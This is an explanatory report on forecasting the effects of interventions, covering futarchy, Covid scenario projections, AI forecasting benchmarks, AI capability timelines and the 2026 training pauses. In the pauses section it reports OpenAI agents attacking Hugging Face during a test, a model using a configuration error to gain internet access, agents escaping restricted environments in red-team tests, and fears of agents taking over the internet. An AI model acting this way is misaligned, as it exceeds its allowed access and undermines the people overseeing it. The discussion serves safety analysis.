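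The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that even a perfect conditional market gives only P(Y|X), whereas the decision maker needs P(Y|do(X)). Suppose people trade on Monday, a weather forecast reveals the storm's severity on Tuesday, and officials decide on Wednesday. On Monday, a contract on deaths if officials order an evacuation is worth $0.22, and one on deaths if they don't is worth $0.06. Both prices are correct, because officials are more likely to order an evacuation when the storm is severe. But an official who mistook the difference for the effect of evacuating would cancel an evacuation that saves lives.

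*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces the objection to earlier posts by Anders_H in 2015 and Caspar Oesterheld in 2017. Anders_H's post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States will suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton becomes president. In the example, Kim Jong-Un's hold on power in North Korea affects both the election and the risk of an attack. The market price implies a one in three chance of an attack if she wins, but part of that figure reflects what her victory would reveal about Kim's hold on power.

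A reader of the post asked when people learn whether Kim is still in power. If traders already know, their prices include it, and they learn nothing more about him from her victory. Prices are misleading when something that affects both the decision and the outcome becomes known after people trade but before the decision.

This suggests the easiest remedy, which is to keep the market open until the decision and let people with the officials' information trade in it. On Tuesday, once everyone knows the storm is severe, the two contracts are worth $0.30 and $0.50, and the comparison correctly favours evacuation. The remedy fails if the officials act on information that traders never get.

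A second remedy is to let the market make the decision, so that no official can act on private information. Dynomight uses a thought experiment with two coins to argue that this doesn't solve the problem. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund the trades on the other coin. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how Bolton Bailey turned the thought experiment into a real market on the forecasting site Manifold. In a version quoted in Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, coin A lands heads 60% of the time and coin B is a trick coin.

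Suppose coin B is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that never does, and the organisers will reveal which shortly before trading closes. Until then, traders should value a contract on coin B at almost $1, because it pays if the coin always lands heads and they get their money back if it never does. But anyone who flipped coin B before the announcement would get heads only half the time, and would do better with coin A. After the announcement, the prices are right and the market picks the better coin.

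So a decision based on a market's closing prices can be a good one even though the earlier prices mislead anyone who acts on them. How serious this flaw is depends on how much relevant news arrives after people trade. There may be little if a company is choosing between two shop sites next week, but there will be a great deal if people are trading two years ahead on how a war would go if a certain candidate won. Most people who quote prices of this second kind do so long before the decision.

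The third remedy is for officials to decide some cases at random and settle only the contracts for those cases. Severe storms would then be equally common with and without evacuation, so the prices would be $0.09 and $0.14, as they should be. But officials would sometimes have to leave people in the path of a severe storm because of a coin toss, and not evacuating them raises the chance of deaths from 0.30 to 0.50.

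Randomising only a few cases limits this harm but gives traders little reason to take part. Suppose officials randomise 5% of storms, half of them to evacuation. A contract on either option then settles in 2.5% of storms and is refunded in the rest. A trader who pays $0.09 for a contract worth $0.14 makes an average profit of about an eighth of a cent, and has money tied up in the meantime. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* quotes a comment that people in ordinary conditional markets similarly won't bother to correct a wrong price if they expect a refund.

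### The Covid-19 scenario projections

Epidemic modellers avoid part of this problem by building a model of how a disease spreads and changing one of its inputs, so they don't have to infer an intervention's effect from how often it accompanied good or bad outcomes. One of the largest projects of this kind is the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which brought together several modelling teams starting in December 2020. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compares the hub's projections with what happened.

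The Hub completed 16 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022 and published 14 of them. The other two were a practice round and a round whose assumptions the Omicron variant made obsolete before release. Each round had four scenarios, usually combining two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, for each state and the whole country. The organisers averaged the teams' probabilities after removing the highest and lowest values, a method that keeps the combined range wide when the teams disagree.

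Howerton and colleagues first checked the assumptions about 19 of the 28 uncertain factors in the 14 published rounds, which were all that the data allowed. For 14 of the 19, the true value lay between the two assumed levels for all or most of the period. They could not check the assumptions about distancing rules and similar measures, which are the interventions that governments control most directly.

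New variants caused the most problems, invalidating the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks. The organisers took about five weeks on average to get from fixed scenarios to published results, so part of that time had passed before anyone saw the projections. From the thirteenth round onwards, the organisers included a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity as one of the uncertain factors. Howerton and colleagues judged that those last four rounds remained valid throughout. The modellers had turned part of the catch-all into a scenario by specifying roughly what a new variant would do, without needing to know which one would come.

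To judge the models separately from the assumptions, Howerton and colleagues then kept only the scenarios closest to reality and dropped all weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant. This left 31% of the projected weeks across all scenarios. The error score in the table below penalises ranges that are wide or miss the outcome, and a ratio below 1 means the Hub did better.

| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
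|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the Hub's combined 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Hub's error score, relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hub's error score, relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Even in weeks when the assumptions were roughly right, the combined range missed about 21% of outcomes instead of the intended 5%, though the typical team alone did far worse. The comparison with four-week forecasts puts the Hub at a disadvantage because those forecasts could use much more recent data for most of the period. It also favours the Hub in one respect, because Howerton and colleagues chose the Hub's most realistic scenarios afterwards, whereas the four-week forecasts were not selected in hindsight.

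The Hub was weakest at predicting turning points. The direction of its central projection (rising, falling or flat) was correct 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The Hub predicted only 24% of the increases, which are what hospitals most need to know about.

Projections could be wrong even when their assumptions were realistic. Two rounds in 2021 included the true transmissibility of the Delta variant in their assumptions, yet their projections missed both the timing and the size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues think this happened because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. But the two rounds at the start of the Omicron wave were very accurate over three months. South African data had already shown what the variant could do, and people's behaviour was fairly stable.

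If the Hub's models had been well calibrated, the most realistic scenarios should have given the best projections, but they did so in only 57% of the comparisons. In the rest, an error in the model presumably offset an error in the scenario's assumptions.

The record is therefore decent evidence that a group of models can project an epidemic for a few months if the main assumptions are right. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of interventions. US officials used the projections to help decide whether to vaccinate children and whom to offer a new booster. Those decisions depended on the difference between a scenario with the vaccine and one without it, and Howerton and colleagues say they did not evaluate such differences.

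### When is the difference between two scenarios right?

The estimated effect of a vaccine, like CBO's estimated cost of a bill, is a difference between two forecasts, so it can be right even when both forecasts are wrong. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, work out when this happens for statistical models estimated from past data. In a simplified version of their model, an outcome *y* depends on a policy variable *x* and another variable *z*:

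*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cz* + random error

In the past, *z* has also moved with *x*:

*z* = *d* + *ex* + random error

If a government raises *x* by *δ*, the random errors, the constants and any error in measuring the starting point are the same with and without the increase, so they cancel out of the difference between the two scenarios. The remaining difference depends on how *z* responds.

| What happens to *z* when the government changes *x* | True difference in *y* | Model that holds *z* fixed | Model that leaves *z* out |
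|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | *bδ* | Right | Wrong by *ceδ* |
| It responds as it did in the past | (*b* + *ce*)*δ* | Wrong by *ceδ* | Right |
| It responds in a new way | Depends on the new response | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |

Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate by 1 point. This directly lowers inflation by 0.2 points and also cuts consumer demand by 1%, which lowers inflation by another 0.3 points, for a full effect of 0.5 points. An economist who uses a detailed model but holds demand at its baseline level will forecast a fall of only 0.2 points, while one who uses a cruder model that ignores demand will forecast the full 0.5.

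In the storm example, ignoring the storm's severity gave a very misleading answer because severity influences the decision to evacuate. Demand is different because the interest rate changes it. A forecaster should adjust for the causes of a decision without holding its consequences fixed.

In the last row of the table, the past relation between *x* and *z* is not invariant, and neither model can be trusted. Hendry and Pretis suggest testing for this by finding past occasions when *x* shifted abruptly and checking whether its relation to *z* shifted at the same time. They applied this test to UK data from 1861 to 2006, for a scenario in which unemployment is 2 points lower and workers' share of national income responds. Unemployment had shifted abruptly four times, and its relation to inflation had clearly shifted too. A model that left out inflation would therefore give the wrong answer for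 that scenario.

Their second example did better on the test. They used data on Indonesian farming from 1962 to 2012 to estimate the effect of a two-standard-deviation increase in temperature variability. With rainfall held fixed, growth in farm output fell by about 1.7 percentage points a year. But past years with more variable temperatures had also been drier, and including the loss of rain raised the effect to 2.6 points. A model without rainfall also gave 2.6 points. In a linear model the last two calculations should give almost the same answer, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

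The test found no sign that the link between variable temperatures and low rainfall had changed in four unusual years. This is weak evidence from a record of 51 years, and it doesn't show that variable temperatures cause low rainfall. Two of those years, 1982 and 1997, had strong El Niño events that brought drought to Indonesia. If El Niño causes both the variability and the drought, a rise in variability from some other cause might not affect rainfall, and 1.7 would be the better estimate. Hendry and Pretis say that causation is hard to establish here.

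The usual measure of uncertainty does not show whether a scenario goes too far. In the simplest case, the estimated difference is *b̂δ*, where *b̂* is the estimate of *b*, and its standard error is *δ* times that of *b̂*. If *b̂* is −0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, a rise of 1 point changes inflation by −0.5 ± 0.2 and a rise of 10 points by −5 ± 2. Both results are 2.5 standard errors from zero, so they look equally well established, even if the past data contain no rise of more than 1 point.

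### AI forecasters in a simulated world

Researchers can rerun a computer game, which they can't do with a pandemic to see what would have happened without the vaccine. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. An AI model reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60, then forecasts events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. The game then continues without human players, and the forecasts are checked against what happens.

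Lee and colleagues first tested forecasts with no intervention, using 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 games. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Nine selected models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.220 and 0.313. Their average was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead but 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The models had almost no trouble answering questions about turn 60, so the errors came from forecasting and not from misreading the report.

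To test forecasts of interventions, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and ran the copy forward. In one experiment they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they gave it 500 gold. They scored each model's forecasts, made with and without information about the change, against the altered game. All nine models scored better on average with the information, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

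The results were less encouraging for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model tested separately from the nine. With a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real intervention, a switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the intervention and not just to the word "if", but its forecasts under the intervention were much worse than always answering 50%.

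These experiments are small demonstrations, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and two interventions can't establish how well AI models forecast the effects of interventions in general. The experiments also score forecasts against whether an event happens in the altered game, not how much the intervention changed its probability. A model could therefore score well by predicting success for a civilisation that would have prospered without the intervention. Measuring the change in probability would require running each game many times, both with and without the intervention, using different random events. Lee and colleagues suggest such repeated runs as a way to score probabilities in future work.

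The game is also a much more closed system than a society. Its rules are fixed, and simple programs control the civilisations, so nobody can respond to an intervention in a way the rules don't allow. Even so, the models badly underestimated the risk of large losses. According to a companion analysis, about half of the outcomes for a civilisation's treasury towards the end of the game fell below the 10th percentile of the model's forecast, when only about 10% should have.

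### AI forecasts of real experiments

Randomised trials offer a real-world test of such forecasts because they can measure an intervention's effect. Many economists publish a detailed plan before a trial starts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to AI models and asked them to predict the results. The studies' findings all appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models had no internet access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which report randomised trials.

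Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations so that she could compare trials with different outcomes. If test scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, for example, an effect of 0.05 is 5 points. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was tested on 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Most of the effects were small, so even predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

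The next table gives average squared errors on those 21 papers, which count large misses more heavily.

| Forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting no effect | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was about 39% lower than that of the simple average. Some of its remaining error comes from the trials themselves, because a trial with a limited number of participants measures the true effect only roughly. In the papers where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the model's squared error was 0.015 after the subtraction. The newer models differ little, and she notes that differences between models are not always statistically significant.

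The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain 80% of the results. The ranges from five of the six models contained between 75% and 83%, while GPT-5.1's contained only 65%. Errors were generally larger where the ranges were wider, so a government could use the ranges to choose which policies most need a trial.

The models might have predicted well because they had already seen some of the results. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports, and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled none from the papers she kept, though they recalled some from those she excluded. She also removed the papers that each model had predicted best, up to about half of the sample. The models still beat the simple average on the rest, so a few leaked results are unlikely to explain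 their success.

Selection is a bigger limitation. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 possible questions from 39 papers, but only about a tenth ended up in the main sample. Most of the others had no clear match among the published results, or she could not convert the results to a common scale. She also chose trials with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to predict. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether an official would do better to consult an AI model or an economist.

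The effect of a trial is also easier to forecast than the effect of most policies. Both groups in a trial live through the same recession or election, so those events largely cancel out of the measured effect, as they do in Hendry and Pretis's scenario differences. And a trial is usually too small to change the system around it. If a city trains 500 unemployed people, they may find work sooner than a similar group without training, and an AI model may predict how much sooner. If the government then trains everyone who is out of work, the trainees will compete with one another for the same jobs, and employers may change what they pay and whom they hire. A model's good record of forecasting trial results is little evidence that it can forecast the effect of training everyone.

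## How far does this limit forecasts of AI capabilities?

Most forecasts of AI capabilities extend a trend. The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people would need for the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* days, then in *t* days it will be

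*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

This formula has no terms for money, chips, researchers or laws. Anyone who uses it assumes that whatever produced the past doublings will keep producing them at the same rate, and that nobody will deliberately slow it down.

### What the trend lines hold constant

*AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, lists several things that could bend METR's line. Growth in computing power could slow as companies run into limits on chip production, energy, investment or hiring. AI systems could bend the line upwards by speeding up the research that produces their successors. The group also expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, even if research doesn't speed up, because a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon.

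Small changes in the doubling time change the forecast a great deal. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It forecast about 170 days over the next two years or so, which would bring the 50% horizon to two weeks of work around the start of 2028. The table applies different doubling times to a period of 850 days, a little over two years.

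| Doubling time | Basis | Growth of the horizon in 850 days |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Historical average | 17-fold |
| 170 days | Redwood Research's forecast | 32-fold |
| 135 days | 2025 | 79-fold |
| 120 days | Later readings of about four months | 136-fold |

So far, the doublings have come faster than the forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although in March METR lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) both give about four months. The forecast runs until 2028, so it could still turn out right if progress slows.

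A forecast that AI will reach a two-week time horizon may be difficult to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and two weeks is about 80 working hours.

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into one score. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. In the group's model, every tenfold increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) adds the same number of points, and better software adds further points each year. If, for illustration, half of the 15 points came from compute and half from software, a chip shortage that halved the growth of compute on this logarithmic scale would slow the index's rise to about 11 points a year, or 45 points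 in four years instead of 60.

The index has already had one structural break, when growth sped up. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast about 14 points too low two years later.

### New methods and scarce chips

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much compute to pretrain each new GPT model as it had used for the one before. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Staying on the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ calculations.

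OpenAI didn't have the chips to do this comfortably. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have needed at least 200,000, probably more, for about three months. The company also needed chips to serve its customers and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You called unrealistic. Spreading the increase over three years lowers the requirement to about 4.6-fold a year.

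Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, so OpenAI had less reason to build a giant model. A forecast of pretraining compute would therefore have been badly wrong in 2025, but a forecast of capabilities would have been reasonably accurate. Redwood Research judged that progress that year was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate.

Companies want more capable models and will change methods to get them, which is a reason to forecast what models can do rather than how companies will build them. But a replacement method may not arrive in time. If the methods that need less compute had come two years later, the chip shortage might have slowed capability growth too.

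### AI's part in AI research

The AI Futures Project tries to forecast when AI will take over the research that improves it. Its first milestone is the automated coder, a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Until 2026, the group predicted this by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons and guessing how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Its forecasters disagreed about the required length and weren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

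In August 2026, they added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift an automated coder would provide and *d* is the doubling time in months, then

months until an automated coder = *d* × log₂[(*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)]

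Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, put *U* at 2, *A* at 20 and *d* at 5 months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028.

The answer is very sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of 4, though Kokotajlo accepted that they probably overestimate their own speed-up. The survey answers also imply a shorter doubling time, about 3.5 months after allowing for an unusually strong model.

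| Uplift today | Months to an automated coder, doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |

The estimates range from 9 to 33 months before anyone allows for a pause, a chip shortage or a new law.

Changes in modelling have moved the dates even further. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its previous model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later. The delay came mainly from a change in how it modelled AI's contribution to research before coding is fully automated, and less from new evidence. By the following summer, the project had moved its estimates slightly earlier.

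### Dates without a slowdown

Readers could easily have taken all these dates as predictions of what would really happen, and in August 2026 the group acknowledged that it had not been clear about this. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government action. But the forecasters hadn't thought much about whether to include such slowdowns, and some had assumed that the forecasts excluded them. They decided that from then on their forecasts would be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

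The ambiguity makes the older forecasts hard to score. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, gave a median of mid-2032 for the automated coder, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Suppose that governments halt AI research in 2029 and no automated coder exists in 2033. This would count modestly against the forecast if it allowed for a slowdown, but if it assumed no slowdown, it could no longer be tested.

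The group chose the no-slowdown condition because it thought this would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. There is a good case for that, since someone who knows a lot about AI research may know little about Congress or the Chinese government. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also recommend conditional questions, but they want several. They suggest asking how AI timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because officials can't learn from a single probability what difference their decisions would make.

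"As fast as is technically feasible" is also a strict condition. AI companies had already paused some training by the time the group adopted it, so taken literally, the condition had already failed. The forecasts remain useful only if small departures from full speed cause small delays.

The forecasters also adjusted the model's results for what it might be missing. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. He also cut the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of general allowance for the possibility that an argument is flawed. Halstead would get from 70% to 60% if he thought the model had a one in five chance of being badly wrong, and that in that case the milestone had only a 20% chance of arriving in time.

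Lifland also lengthened his forecast, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. He had some evidence that such adjustments help. The group's earlier model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, by December 2028. He had moved his own median to 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, became slightly more confident because forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself, and the group acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. All three methods also assume no slowdown, so a long halt would make them all wrong at once.

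None of these adjustments allows for a deliberate slowdown, so Halstead's 60% is his probability that an automated coder will exist in January 2030 if no such slowdown occurs. For example, if a long halt had a 20% chance of starting soon and cut the chance of the milestone to 10%, the unconditional probability would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The group's best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and the American and Chinese governments react. In August 2026, the forecasters compared the scenario with events and estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of that speed, they would expect an automated coder in mid-2027.

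That is a good result for such a specific scenario. The part about early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. The scenario also had Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. Epoch's index suggests a gap of about four months, though Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger.

The scenario did worse on what governments and the public would do. In it, the Chinese state was merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power by mid-2026. The forecasters had not heard of this happening and thought they probably would have, though they say they aren't experts on China. They said their biggest error was predicting that public attention to AI would increase. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they suspected the survey was a poor measure.

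In this scenario, technical trends were easier to predict than political decisions, as Newman and colleagues found with the ozone layer. But this is one scenario, and its authors graded it themselves. They left out predictions they had graded earlier and didn't grade one about a Chinese company's computing power because they lacked data. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether forecasters' probabilities are reliable.

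An error in one part of a forecast may also lead to errors in others. If the Chinese government had consolidated its AI industry in 2026, American companies and officials might have responded by spending more or by negotiating a slowdown. A forecaster who misjudges the politics of 2026 could therefore also be wrong about AI capabilities in 2028.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's condition

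Other forecasts are conditional on the predicted event happening by a certain date. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050.

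It would be easy to report this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the even chance applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall probability is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

This is approximate, because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers may not give the median expert's own overall probability. The overall probability reaches 50% after 2050, in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

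The experts could take into account the possibility that governments or companies will slow AI down, so this forecast would still count as wrong if a five-year halt made it miss. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on no such halt, so a halt would mean that their condition had not been met.

The forecasts also use different milestones. An automated coder could replace programmers at one company without matching top professionals in law or medicine. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Reframing the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Comparing Kokotajlo's 2028 directly with the institute's 2050 therefore exaggerates how much the forecasters disagree about technology.

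### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

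OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. The company said in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

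Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meanwhile called for a wider slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

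- independent evaluators working inside each AI company, with access similar to an employee's
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible

He did not propose a halt, but he thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer.

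In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a law to slow AI down, though he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The law would include a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a voluntary 14-day version. It also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

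Outsiders can't easily check these delays. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The 14-day wait exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the documents for its stock market listing. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that some delay probably took place, because a false statement in such documents carries legal risk.

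Amodei's evaluators could help with this, but the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A forecast's condition of no slowdown can therefore fail without anyone outside the company knowing by how much. For example, OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before it told the public.

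OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of limit. He wants companies to agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until researchers can understand and monitor AI systems better, as Rosario (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Companies would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

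Some interventions are reactions to forecasts. Pachocki warned that AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027 and exceed researchers' ability to monitor it, and Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months served a similar purpose. If companies or governments respond strongly enough, their response will make these forecasts wrong.

### How long are the delays?

The AI Futures Project has used its model to estimate how much Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposed law would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives results for two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which fully automates AI research, and a top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

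| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures are medians from wide distributions. Lifland generously assumed that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He assumed that Anthropic maintains the shorter one while AI progress accelerates. The six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

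A waiting period slows research because researchers have to work with older models. The uplift method can be used to roughly estimate the slowdown. If uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, a model that is 2.5 months old provides 2^(−0.5), or about 71%, of the newest model's extra speed. When the newest model makes programmers twice as fast, the older one makes them 1.7 times as fast, so the loss is small. When the newest makes them 20 times as fast, the older one makes them only about 14 times as fast. Waiting therefore slows research more as AI takes over more of the work, which fits Lifland's larger delays for the later milestone.

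Delaying one pretraining run has a much smaller effect because the rest of the research continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods, test them in smaller experiments and use them when the run begins. This can recover much of the lost time.

These estimates need some caution. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and his group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported. Low estimates for modest measures support the group's case for stronger ones. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, and anyone can change the model's assumptions on the group's website. But AI research has not yet been fully automated, so there is no record to test the model against.

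An estimated delay is the difference between two runs of the same model, so some errors will cancel, as they can in Hendry and Pretis's scenarios. A mistake about today's uplift, for example, might move both dates by a similar amount. But a mistake about how strongly better AI speeds up research would not cancel, because the waiting period slows progress by withholding that speedup. If new models help researchers less than the group thinks, making researchers wait for them will delay progress less than the group estimates.

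### Short pauses and long halts

The available data do not show that the pauses of 2026 changed the trend. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the OpenAI model released in early September a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. This rise of about 16 points a year is close to the earlier pace and hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, unless most of the acceleration was in unreleased models. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

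This is weak evidence that the pauses had no effect, since companies had probably trained much of that autumn's releases before pausing. The effect would also be very hard to see. The index rises 15 points a year, so even a complete stop would leave it only slightly lower than it would otherwise have been, unless the stop were long.

| Length of a complete stop | Points lost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
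| 11 days | 0.5 | Two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points for the same model |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | |
| 2 years | 30 | GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 |

OpenAI's 11-day pause is therefore about as large as a routine revision of the data. The pause covered only OpenAI, so other companies could keep raising the best score.

For the same reason, a long pause by one company or country may delay the most advanced AI by much less than the length of the pause. If the leader is four months ahead and stops for two years while its rivals continue at the same pace, the best AI in the world stops improving for only four months, until the rivals catch up. If Epoch's index is right about the gap between American and Chinese models, a halt in the United States alone would have roughly this effect. The delay would be longer if Chinese companies depend on American advances, and thezvi suspects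 that they would not push the frontier very far by themselves.

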